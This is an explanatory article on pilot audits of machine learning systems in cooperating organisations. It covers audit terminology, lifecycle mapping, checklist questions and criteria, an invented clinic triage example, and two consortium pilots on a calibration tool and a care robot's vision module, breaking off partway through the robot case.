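# Pilot audits of machine learning systems in the organisations that use them

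## What is a pilot audit of a machine learning system?

A pilot audit is a trial examination of a real machine learning system, carried out with the cooperation of the organisation that builds or uses it. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer, so auditors cannot tell what a system will do just by reading its code. The people who run a pilot want to learn about the system and to test whether their way of auditing works.

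*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which auditors worked with a product owner, a lead developer and a lead designer on a tool, then close to market, that recommends settings for a complex safety component. Unlike accountants, who know which ledgers to ask for, the auditors had no agreed standard for which records a machine learning team should keep or which tests to run on the model. They and the team had to work that out together first.

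Part of the gap has closed since. In July 2025 the international standards organisation published requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which a company runs its AI work (ISO, 2025). These certificates cover the company rather than any one tool. Rules for the tools are coming more slowly. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, takes full effect only in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The standards meant to support the law are also disputed, and in late November 2026 the European Ombudsman was still pressing for more openness in how they are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An auditor of a single system therefore has to improvise much of the audit.

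### The parties and the kinds of audit

The auditor is the person or body that examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria. The auditee is the organisation whose system or procedures the auditor examines. The auditee may have built the system itself, or it may have bought the system from someone else and be only the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Audit criteria are the requirements against which the auditor judges the evidence. Without them, an auditor can describe a system but has no basis for calling anything in it a failure. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), criteria can include laws, contracts, industry standards and the organisation's own policies. The audit's scope sets which systems, stages of work and risks it covers.

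The ISO guidelines classify audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation. In a third-party audit, the auditor is a public authority or an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body.

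AI researchers have borrowed these labels but use them in conflicting ways. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, divide outsiders into "external" auditors, whom the organisation hires, and "third-party" auditors, whom it does not. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts hired contractors as second-party. Benbouzid and colleagues use "second-party" for someone from another team in the same company. Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that scrutiny by journalists, non-profits and academics is by convention not called an audit.

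| Usage | A colleague from another team | An outside firm that the auditee pays | A journalist or non-profit with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | First-party | First-party if it acts on the auditee's behalf, third-party if it certifies independently | Not covered |
| Cen and Alur | Internal | External | Third-party |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | First-party | Second-party | Third-party |
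| Benbouzid and colleagues | Second-party | Third-party | Black-box audit |
| Raji and colleagues | First-party | Third-party, if independent | Not an audit |

The definition of "third-party" matters because the term is also used to signal independence. A firm paid by the auditee may count as a third party under one usage and not under another. For pilots, the most practical definition is the broad one, in which a third-party audit is any audit by a body outside the auditee, whether or not that body sees internal material. Readers then also need to know who pays the auditor and what the auditor sees.

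What an auditor can examine depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see the outputs, as anyone can with a search engine. With internal access, the auditor can also ask for code, training data, design documents or logs. Some levels of access fall between these two.

Internal auditors usually have more access to a system than outside auditors, but an outsider can sometimes know more about it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) pairs internal teams with full access, trusted third parties with partial access and outside researchers with black-box access, while stressing that the categories overlap. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the counterexample of Apollo Research, an outside lab that tests AI models for safety, which worked with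 OpenAI under an arrangement that gave it highly sensitive technical information. A company may also withhold technical information from its own internal auditor, who can then check whether a safeguard looks sound on paper but not whether it works.

Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and someone wants to know whether it treats women and men alike. In a process audit, the auditor asks who in the company is responsible for the risk of bias, reads the records of past checks and interviews the staff who made them. In a technical audit, the auditor examines the system's code, data, model or outputs, for instance by submitting matched applications from women and men and comparing the scores. A company can pass either audit and fail the other, for example if it has good procedures but a biased model.

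### "Audit" and "evaluation"

Benbouzid and colleagues explain that ISO's standard for bodies that certify management systems uses "audit" and "auditor", while its standard for bodies that certify products uses "evaluation" and "evaluator". By that usage, checking how a company approves new models is an audit, and testing one of the models is an evaluation. The research literature uses "audit" for both, and Benbouzid and colleagues knowingly do the same, although their own work is mainly about products.

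"Evaluation" in the product standard also has a narrower meaning than the word suggests. The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) glossary entry *Evaluation* reproduces the standard's definition, which is a combination of selection and determination, meaning choosing what to examine and establishing its characteristics. Deciding whether the product passes and issuing a statement to that effect are later steps. The split does not hold throughout the standards, since ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the general vocabulary for this kind of work, lists products and services among the things that one can audit.

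The looseness matters because "audit" carries expectations from older industries. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take three of them from aerospace:

- The auditor is independent and comes from outside.
- The procedure is systematic and traceable, and follows a standard or certification framework.
- The tests match the level of the requirement, so that a requirement on a whole system calls for a test of the whole system and not of one component.

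Much of what people call AI auditing does not meet these conditions, and it often lacks independent oversight. The second condition is harder for a pilot to meet because its organisers may still be working out the standard it should follow.

### Planning, fieldwork and reporting

Benbouzid and colleagues took the outline of their procedure from information systems auditing, the older practice of checking an organisation's computer systems and the controls around them. They modelled it on the three-phase framework of ISACA, a professional association in that field.

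In the planning phase, the auditor reads any earlier audit reports, learns how the system's parts work together, and assesses its risks. The auditor and auditee share a lifecycle model, which sets out the steps a team takes to specify, build, deploy and monitor the system. Auditors in established fields would consult records of past failures at this point. Machine learning has no adequate records of this kind, so Benbouzid and colleagues started with self-assessment questions that the European Commission had published for AI developers, and kept those that fitted the steps under examination. The auditor also decides which skills the audit team needs, often from several disciplines, and ends the phase with a roadmap for the rest of the work.

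During fieldwork, the auditor gathers evidence from two sources. The first is information the auditee discloses, such as design documents, descriptions of the training data, and summaries of the model's purpose and performance. The auditor has to trust that this information is correct, and some documents the auditor needs may not exist. The second source is tests that the auditor runs, such as querying a database or sending inputs to the model and inspecting the outputs. Tests can confirm or contradict what the auditee disclosed, but they require access, which the auditee may have to set up specially.

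In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) prefer an arrangement between these two. The auditee runs the tests and submits the results, and the auditor checks that they are genuine, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues, who work at the audit firm BABL AI, argue that auditors who do their own testing end up judging their own work. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. Their argument is strongest where the criteria are settled. In a pilot, it is often unclear whether the auditee thought of the right test, and checking that the results are genuine does not settle that.

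Benbouzid and colleagues run into the same difficulty with what they call compliance testing, in which the auditor compares what the team specified with what it built. This can expose thin documentation of the data, poor explanations to users, or a measure of quality that does not suit the task. More than twenty measures of machine learning quality are in use, and they can contradict one another. But if the auditor only holds the system to the developers' own idea of quality, the auditor will miss whatever the developers overlooked.

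Benbouzid and colleagues suggest two ways to address this. The auditor can ask the developers to write a structured argument for why the system is good enough to use, and then challenge its assumptions and evidence. Or the auditor can design new tests for things the developers never checked, though custom tests make audits harder to compare.

In the reporting phase, the auditor compiles the results, recommends remedies and sets the conditions for another round. A date or an event, such as a move into a new social setting or a build-up of complaints, can trigger the next round. The auditor is also supposed to make sure the auditee acts on the recommendations before then. Because a system may behave differently in daily use than under test, Benbouzid and colleagues suggest building in checks that run during operation and leave a record for the next audit. They present the phases in sequence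 but want auditing to be continuous, since teams revise machine learning systems quickly and often.

### Why organisations volunteer

Benbouzid and colleagues' main argument to organisations is that early audits reduce costs. If an audit takes place just before launch or later, developers can no longer easily trace a failure to its cause or reconstruct why they made a choice. An early audit shows them what to write down while they still know it, which makes it cheaper to comply with upcoming laws. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) adds a more general incentive for organisations that deploy AI, since an independent audit lets them assess and improve their software development and quality management.

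A pilot can also show whether an organisation is ready to be audited at all. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards. In practice, this depends on whether auditors can get the access they need and whether the necessary records of the work exist. Teams in a fast-moving industry tend to treat documentation as optional, and it is better to find the gaps in a pilot than during a regulator's review.

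These reasons come from advocates of auditing, and are not findings about why particular companies took part. The two pilots in *Pragmatic auditing* took place among members of etami, a consortium for ethical and trustworthy AI. Such organisations are probably more willing than most to open their files, and perhaps better prepared.

Auditors want pilots for their own reason: many more audit methods have been proposed than tried. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. Of these documents, 65.5% conceived or proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. A procedure that looks complete on paper can fail on the first day because the records it requires do not exist.

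A pilot therefore differs from certification, which ISO/IEC defines as a third party's formal statement that something has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. For certification, the requirements must be set before the examination starts, and someone must decide whether the object meets them. Lam and colleagues want a definite pass or fail so that outsiders can act on the outcome. A pilot gives a company no certificate to show its customers. It can end in recommendations alone, and its organisers may skip whole stages or revise their questions along the way. A pilot that finds no fault is also hard to interpret, because the system may be sound or the untried method may have missed the fault.

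A pilot differs from research done without the organisation's consent in what the investigator can see and who controls the result. Journalists and academics who probe a system from outside need nobody's permission to begin or to publish, but Cen and Alur note that black-box evidence does not show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In a pilot, the auditor can ask the developers directly. However, the auditee has a say in what the auditor sees and often in what the public hears. According to Lam and colleagues, most audits go unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

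Consent also allows the two sides to agree on criteria in advance. The news organisation ProPublica had no such agreement when it investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Vadlamani and colleagues recount the dispute that followed. ProPublica judged fairness by how often the tool wrongly flagged people of different races as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the right test was calibration, meaning whether a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Because they had not agreed on a measure beforehand, each side could defend its verdict by its own.

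## How do the auditor and the organisation agree on terms and scope?

Auditors, software engineers and data scientists often use the same words for different things, and a pilot can go wrong before anyone notices. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) compares two of these vocabularies, starting with the word "testing". A software engineer tests a component by running it under specified conditions and comparing each response with the expected one. Each test case passes or fails, and the engineer finds and fixes the fault in the code behind each failure. A data scientist tests a model by running it on labelled examples that it did not see in training and reporting an overall score, such as the share of traffic signs it recognised. The data scientist usually doesn't report which signs the model got wrong,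 because a trained model has no single faulty line to repair. If the score is too low, the team trains a new model and tests it on new data, so that they can't build the model to fit the old test.

The word "specification" also causes misunderstanding. To a software engineer, it means a complete and precise description of the required behaviour. Nobody can write one for a model that learns to recognise traffic signs from photographs. The team can only set targets, such as an accuracy of at least 95%, perhaps with 99.9% confidence that the true figure is no lower. An auditor trained in software who asks for the specification and receives only a one-line target may think the team has been negligent.

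"Validation" has at least two meanings. In NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, it means checking that a system meets the needs of its intended use, which requires knowing who will use it and for what. Data scientists also use the word for checking a model on held-back data. According to the consultancy Sogeti's *How to Avoid Confusing the Terminology in Machine Learning*, software testers would usually swap the data scientists' labels, "test data" and "validation data".

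Published definitions do not settle what "test" means, because they conflict. NIST treats testing as one method of evaluation, for example scoring a system on how many inputs from a dataset it answers as expected. *AI Assurance* (2026) reserves "test" for a pass-or-fail check on a single case and calls scoring over a dataset "evaluation". A team that follows *AI Assurance* could truthfully tell an auditor who follows NIST that it has never tested how well its model answers, even if it had scored the model on a dataset. In August 2026 NIST was still asking for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification, alongside its draft method for assessing AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

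"Quality" often means a model's score to a data scientist, while the manager of a service may care more about whether staff can use the answers. "Risk" usually means possible harm to people or to the business, but auditors also use it in other ways. Lam and colleagues note that the EU's rules for auditing online platforms include "detection risk", the risk that the auditor misses a problem.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, met these difficulties when they tested an assessment method on two real systems: a tool that tags business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. People from different fields understood "harm", "data" and even "AI system" differently. People at the drug company AstraZeneca also disagreed about what counted as AI. One user of the housing tool found the questions so far from their usual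 way of thinking that the user doubted having been any help. Tying each question to work the interviewee has actually done helps more than a glossary, which would not have solved this problem alone.

### Mapping the system

Benbouzid and colleagues do this with their lifecycle model, which divides the work on a machine learning system into four phases:

- In formalisation, the team sets out the system's goals, its users, the people it affects, and the measures by which the team will judge it.
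- In data management, the team specifies, collects, cleans and extracts the data and checks its quality.
- In model management, the team specifies the model, chooses its input features, trains it and checks the result.
- In deployment, the team tries the system in a protected setting, logs its operation, keeps testing it and studies its effects after launch.

Benbouzid and colleagues assign a responsible role and expected documents to the steps of the lifecycle, where many diagrams show only the technical work. They also include a justified decision to proceed or stop for each critical phase. Within each phase, the team should specify before it builds, document while it builds, and keep checking quality. Data gathered after launch feeds back into the assessment of the system's impact.

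To set the scope, the auditor and the team select steps from the map to examine. For each step, they write down which artefacts should exist and who owns them. An artefact is any record the work leaves behind, such as a description of the training data. The auditor may find out this way, before fieldwork starts, that nobody can say who keeps a log the map requires.

Benbouzid and colleagues colour the map to show the audit's coverage, with blue for the steps that the auditors examined. In the text, yellow marks steps that the auditors judged irrelevant, and white marks steps that they could not examine because data or records were missing. But in the captions to the coloured maps, yellow marks steps that were "expected but missing". The difference matters because only a missing step is a finding about the organisation. The share of blue steps is only a rough guide to how thorough an audit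 was, because a step counts the same whether the auditors glanced at a document or ran tests for a week.

Another weakness of the map is that it follows the developers' work. Kim and colleagues use a grid that sets seven stages of a system's life against six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. The auditor can use the grid to identify whom to interview about each stage, including people who never touched the code. In practice, one person often held several roles, and some people who had made the early decisions had left the project. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. When auditors list an artefact's owner, they should therefore check that the owner can still explain it.

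Auditors also still lack an agreed list of records, as Benbouzid and colleagues did. NIST published its first draft of templates for public-facing AI documentation only in the summer of 2026, with comments open until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

### Choosing the questions

Once the steps are chosen, the auditor needs questions to ask about each. Benbouzid and colleagues borrowed self-assessment questions from the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. An expert group completed this checklist in July 2020, after a trial with more than 350 stakeholders. It covers seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability.

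Benbouzid and colleagues put the questions into a database and linked each to one or more steps of the lifecycle, so the auditor can filter them by step in a spreadsheet. If the scope includes the user's experience, for example, the filter returns questions about whether the team explained the system's decisions to users and gave them suitable training. The answers help the auditor identify ethical concerns and then remedies for them. Teams whose projects share a step can also share what they have learned about its risks.

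Using only part of ALTAI is consistent with its purpose. AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* (2020) tells organisations to draw on whatever is relevant to their system and to add to it as they see fit. But the quality of the filter depends on which steps the parties select. If they leave out data collection, they also lose the questions about whose data is missing.

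Many of ALTAI's questions also begin "Did you...?", and a truthful "yes" may reveal little. A contributor to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights warns that an organisation can become very good at proving it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. The writer sees NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft as an attempt to avoid this, because organisations must state their objectives before deciding what to measure. An auditor using ALTAI can similarly ask what evidence would show that a "yes" had made a difference.

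### Criteria modelled on financial auditing

Questions help an auditor explore, but they don't define a good enough answer. Lam and colleagues instead start from criteria. In their "criterion audit", an independent outside auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor first breaks these requirements into verifiable conditions, all of which the system must satisfy. Each condition must be clear enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit.

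The auditor forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion from the documents the auditee submits, and a final opinion after verifying those documents. The auditor then publishes a report with the result for each criterion, and the system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

Lam and colleagues developed criteria for audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. At a minimum, the audit must compare how the tool treats people by sex and by race or ethnicity. The main figure is the impact ratio, which in its simplest form is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 30% of women and 40% of men reach the next round, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under the criteria, the auditee must explain any ratio below 0.8, justify its choice of data, state how it obtained the demographic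 information, and disclose which settings it used.

They added two sets of criteria that the law does not mention. The auditee must have someone who is accountable for bias and can influence changes to the product, and it must have carried out a risk assessment. In their example of why the numbers need this context, the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who counts everyone the tool lists as "selected" would then miss much of the harm.

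Criteria of this kind make audits repeatable and let the auditee know in advance what it must show. But they require a rule worth auditing against, and Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rule makes the audit ineffective, while a narrow one turns it into a checklist. A pilot on a new kind of system may have no suitable rule, in which case the map and the questions can help the parties work out what the criteria should be.

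### Asking the developers for a written argument

The parties can also draw criteria from the developers' reasoning. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest asking for a written argument, an idea that goes back to a proposal by Hauer, Adler and Zweig. Safety engineers call such a document an assurance case. *Fair by design* (2024) describes it as a structured argument, with evidence, for a particular claim about a particular system. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, starts with broad goals such as fairness or safety, and the developers then work out which properties the system needs in order to meet each one.

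The auditor can then challenge the developers' argument. The evidence may be weak, or it may be sound but fail to support the claim. An assumption may be false, or the developers may have left out a goal. An argument gives the auditor more to examine than a test score does, because the auditor cannot tell from a score alone why the team thought it was high enough. Reviewing an argument also requires a capable auditor, since a well-written one can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

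### An invented example

Suppose a group of clinics lets patients send written messages through its website. The group's data team has built a model that marks the messages a nurse should read first. This example and its figures are invented.

The auditor and the team place the system on the lifecycle map and select five steps. They leave out the choice of input features because the model works directly on the message text, and they record that reason.

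| Step | Artefact | Owner | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and measures | Definition of "urgent" and the target score | Head nurse | Which mistakes matter most? | Compare the target with what nurses need |
| Data collection | Description of past messages and how nurses labelled them | Data engineer | Which patients rarely appear in the data? | Have two nurses relabel a sample |
| Model quality | Test results, including each wrong answer | Data scientist | Does the model work equally well for all patients? | Recompute the scores, overall and by group |
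| User experience | Screens and training material | Product manager | Did you explain the model's marks to the nurses? | Watch nurses work through an inbox |
| Operational logging | Record of marks and replies | IT manager | Would anyone notice a missed emergency? | Trace late replies through the log |

The team's specification requires an accuracy of at least 95%. The test set has 1,000 messages, of which nurses labelled 50 urgent. The model marked 60 messages as urgent, and 30 of them were urgent. It therefore made 50 mistakes (30 false alarms and 20 missed urgent messages), so its accuracy is exactly 95% and it passes a compliance test. A program that marked no messages as urgent would also pass, since it would be wrong only about the 50 urgent ones.

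The auditor then splits the results by whether patients wrote in their first language.

| Measure | All 1,000 messages | 800 in a first language | 200 in a second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted correctly | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Marked messages that were urgent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Urgent messages that the model marked | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The model serves both groups equally well by the first two measures. The third shows a gap, because the model caught 28 of 40 urgent messages from patients writing in their first language but only 2 of 10 from the others. Ten messages are few, but if the model were equally good at catching both groups' urgent messages, a gap at least this unlikely would have a probability of less than 1% by Fisher's exact test, which Lam and colleagues prescribe for small samples. The auditor's verdict on fairness depends on which measure the parties agreed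 to use. ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS disagreed about the same kind of choice.

The verdict on accuracy also depends on how much confidence the specification requires. If it had demanded 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy was at least 95%, as in Jöckel and colleagues' example, the model would have failed. From a score of 95% on 1,000 messages, an auditor can be 99.9% confident only that the true accuracy is above roughly 92%. Testing more messages would reduce the uncertainty, but the model would still need to score above 95% on them to pass.

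Suppose the auditor asks for a written argument that the tool is safe. The team writes that nurses read every message by the end of the day, so a missed mark causes a delay of a few hours at most. The auditor checks the log and finds that nobody reads messages on Sundays. Testing the model could not have revealed this mistake, because it concerned the clinic's routine.

### When the specification has blind spots

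Benbouzid and colleagues acknowledge that an audit against the owner's specification misses problems the owner overlooked. The clinics' specification did not mention language, so a model can comply with it and still fail second-language patients. For a similar reason, they doubt that auditors can tell whether a system is really ethical by using an earlier framework for internal audits, in which the participants choose their own ethical principles.

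Custom tests can help close such gaps. In the example, the auditor could take urgent messages that the model marked correctly and rewrite them in the simpler English of a second-language writer. A nurse would confirm that the messages were still urgent, and the auditor would check whether the model still marked them as urgent. But an auditor at another clinic group would write different messages, so nobody could compare the two results directly.

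Losing comparability matters most for certification, where customers and regulators want a certificate to mean the same thing everywhere. In a pilot, finding a serious fault seems more important. The auditor can also limit the loss by reporting the compliance tests separately from the custom tests, so that the compliance results remain comparable. A custom test that exposes a problem can lead to a new question in the shared database, which Benbouzid and colleagues hope others will keep extending.

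A harder problem is that custom tests can miss issues the auditor doesn't think of. Criteria set by outsiders do not fully solve this, because rule-makers also leave things out. The minimum analysis under Local Law 144 covers sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool could disadvantage older or disabled applicants without affecting the required figures. Lam and colleagues also point out that an employer can comply with that law without its tool passing the audit.

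It helps to ask people who did not write the specification, because a tool could meet every line of it and still not be something users want. A designer of the document-tagging tool told Kim and colleagues that the company had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and the company never put the tool into service. Kim and colleagues relied on interviews in these pilots and did not collect the systems' data or performance records, so the pilots show that interviews can reveal such problems, but not how well the full method would judge a system.

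### What to settle in writing

Before fieldwork begins, the auditor and the organisation should write down at least the following:

- They should define the disputed terms, each with an example from the system under audit. For the clinics, "urgent" needs a definition as much as "test" does.
- They should list the lifecycle steps in scope and give a reason for each omission, keeping irrelevant steps apart from those with missing records. The list should also name who chose the risks, because in some programmes the deployer chooses them.
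- Each artefact needs an owner and a delivery date, and the auditor needs the names of people who can explain decisions made by staff who have since left.
- The parties should fix the measures, thresholds, level of confidence, groups for comparison and system settings before anyone sees the results. Otherwise each side can later pick the measure that suits it.
- The auditor should have an explicit right to add custom tests, with an agreement on who pays for them and how the report will present them.
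- They should agree on the possible outcomes, including one for an audit that the auditor could not complete. Kim and colleagues' lowest grade is for inadequate access, and a financial auditor can decline to give an opinion.
- The report should state its level of assurance, meaning how confident the auditor is in the conclusions. Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends explicit levels so that readers know which assumptions remain untested.
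- They should decide who will see the report and what the auditee may change in it. Lam and colleagues would let the auditee correct factual errors and point out material omissions, but nothing more.

The auditor should also check that the listed artefacts exist before promising to examine them. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend a set of auditability criteria for this check. They found in their own pilots that some of one system's data was no longer accessible and that the other system's data was not yet available.

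## What happened when auditors examined a calibration tool and a care robot?

Both systems came from members of etami, the consortium where Benbouzid and colleagues developed their audit procedure. The consortium brings together ten companies, including Siemens, Continental and Volkswagen, and seven universities and research organisations, according to *Etami*, a project page from the Berlin research cluster Science of Intelligence. The paper on the pilots appeared in 2024 but refers to the EU's AI Act as a proposal, so the pilots probably took place around 2022.

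### The calibration tool

The first system came from a first-tier supplier, a company that sells parts directly to the maker of a finished product. It helps engineers calibrate a complex safety component, usually an electrical actuator that moves a heavy object. The component has to work at any outdoor temperature, on slopes and on level ground. Trained engineers have traditionally worked out its settings by hand, and the supplier's model draws on their accumulated knowledge. It gives the engineer a list of recommended settings, best-performing first. The engineer chooses one and applies it to the motor manually.

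The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead developer and the lead designer. Benbouzid and colleagues do not mention talking to any of the engineers who would use the tool, although their main finding concerned those engineers.

The auditors concentrated on formalisation, model management and deployment. They left out data management because the data pipeline belonged to older infrastructure that had already faced substantial scrutiny. The tool also collected no new data and, they write, already complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They used only the ALTAI questions relevant to the steps in scope, and from the answers identified three areas of concern: privacy, transparency and safety.

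The auditors made no recommendations on privacy. The dataset of expert rules contained records that identified people, but a small number of engineers would use the tool locally, and it gathered no further data about them. This conclusion is not very secure, because the auditors skipped the phase in which they would have checked the data themselves.

The auditors were more critical of the tool's transparency. It gave a detailed trace of its procedure and displayed its recommendations clearly. But the interface did not make clear how uncertain a recommendation might be, or that an expert should still supervise the tool's use.

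Most of the auditors' safety advice was about records. They said the developers should keep a history of the design, including reviews, tests and changes, so that someone could trace a later failure to its cause. The developers should also document near-misses, continue to monitor the tool after launch, and write down what performance was acceptable under which conditions and which risks they would accept. For the beta version, the auditors suggested adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for unusual inputs that make a system fail. Setting thresholds for acceptable performance seems the most important recommendation, because without them no test of the model could end in a clear pass or fail.

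### Testing whether engineers rely on the tool too much

The supplier wanted the tool to support engineers without replacing them, so safety depended on the engineers rejecting bad recommendations. Nobody could check whether they did, because the tool kept no log of the settings they chose.

Benbouzid and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was to log each choice and check it afterwards, by rerunning the optimisation or asking other engineers to review it. The second was a dry run in which engineers would see lists in a shuffled or slightly altered order. If they kept choosing the top entry when a better one was lower down, they would be relying on the ranking more than on their own judgement.

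As an invented example, suppose each list has five entries and the auditor shuffles them at random. An engineer who ignores the order will choose the top entry in about 20% of lists, because the setting they prefer is equally likely to land in any of the five places. An engineer who trusts the order completely will choose the top entry every time. If the engineers choose it in 60% of lists, a simple estimate is that they followed the order in half of the lists, which gives 50%, and chose the top entry by chance in a fifth of the other half, which adds 10%.

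People also favour the top of a list for reasons unrelated to trust in AI. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018), a digital library and a reference manager showed real users reading recommendations in random order. The users still favoured the higher places, perhaps because these were more convenient to click. Engineers setting a safety component have more reason to read the whole list. The auditor could test whether they still favour the top by adding a control group of engineers who know that the order is random. Only an extra preference for the top entry among engineers who believe that the tool ranked the list would count as reliance on the tool.

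The auditor also needs to know which setting is best, for instance from trials on a test bench. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To test for both, some of the lists should keep the tool's own order, because an engineer who distrusts the tool entirely could do well on the shuffled lists yet reject good advice in everyday work.

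The proposed log has a similar gap. If an engineer picks the first recommendation, the log cannot show whether they agreed with it or just accepted it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The supplier could ask engineers to note their own setting before they see the list. A sample of cases would be enough, since working out a setting by hand every time would cancel much of the tool's benefit.

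Such a test is worth running even with expert users. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

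The researchers had simulated the AI and planted the errors, so these figures do not predict how often engineers would accept a bad calibration. But they give reason to doubt that expertise alone is a sufficient safeguard. The effort of correcting a mistake may matter too, since an engineer who rejects the whole list has to calibrate the component by hand. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

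Benbouzid and colleagues do not report that anyone ran the shuffled test or added the log.

### Counting what the audit covered

Benbouzid and colleagues' appendix on the calibration tool has an entry for each of 25 steps. The table sorts these entries by what they contain, which gives a more detailed count of audit coverage than the share of blue steps on the lifecycle map.

| Phase | Steps | Describes what exists | Still to be done | Missing | "Not known" | Not relevant or not applicable |
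|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Data management | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Model management | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deployment | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Nine of the 25 entries (36%) are "not known". They include the evaluation metrics, three of the data steps and all five model steps: specification, feature engineering, training, validation and quality assessment. The only missing item is the log. Only eight entries (32%) describe something that exists, and some of those give little detail. For example, the whole entry on user experience is that it is straightforward because domain experts use the system.

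Strangely, the appendix has information about two data steps and none about the model, even though the auditors had put model management in scope and data management out of scope. The lead developer took part and presumably knew how the team had trained the model. The gap may be partly due to some of the development data and models no longer being accessible. The supplier may also have wanted to keep details out of a publication. Readers cannot judge the model's quality from the published account.

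An entry of "not known" is different from a failure, but a coverage percentage does not show the difference. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a guide to checking what companies claim about their AI agents, treats a claim as undecidable when required evidence is missing. By that rule, the claim that the model recommends safe settings was undecidable, while the claim that the tool records engineers' choices would have been false.

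The percentage also depends on the meaning of yellow, which the paper's text and captions define differently. The calculation should exclude irrelevant steps but include those that the auditors expected and found missing. Excluding the three steps in the last column raises the share of informative entries only from 32% to 36%, but an organisation could make its coverage look much better by declaring awkward steps irrelevant.

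The paper's text and appendix also conflict elsewhere. The text describes the component as safety-relevant, but the appendix describes the context as "non-safety critical". The text gives the legacy infrastructure as a reason to skip the data phase, but the appendix marks legacy systems as not applicable.

The two descriptions of safety may be compatible. A wrong setting could be dangerous, but the tool only makes suggestions, and an engineer can reject them. But this reading assumes that engineers do reject bad suggestions, which nobody could check. The auditors would probably have noticed this assumption if they had written down what they meant by "safety-critical". Even the nine people who wrote the paper used the terms on their own lifecycle map inconsistently, so a shared diagram still needs written definitions.

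### The care robot

The second system was part of GARMI, a robot that the Technical University of Munich (TUM) is developing to help elderly people in daily life and to let doctors treat them remotely. The auditors examined its vision module, which uses colour and depth cameras to recognise walls, furniture and the patient. The module builds a three-dimensional skeleton of the patient, estimating the distances between joints and the patient's position relative to the robot, because the robot will later touch the patient.

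During a rehabilitation exercise, the module also uses a machine learning algorithm to classify the patient's facial expression from live video. If the algorithm detects pain, GARMI stops the exercise and goes into standby.

The auditors worked with the project lead, a robotics researcher and the ethicists from the project's original ethical assessment. They found that GARMI's design had received substantial ethical analysis, but work on data and models had not yet produced enough artefacts to audit the whole system. So they drew up a questionnaire based on several of the ALTAI requirements, exchanged it with the project team and left much of the checking to later rounds.

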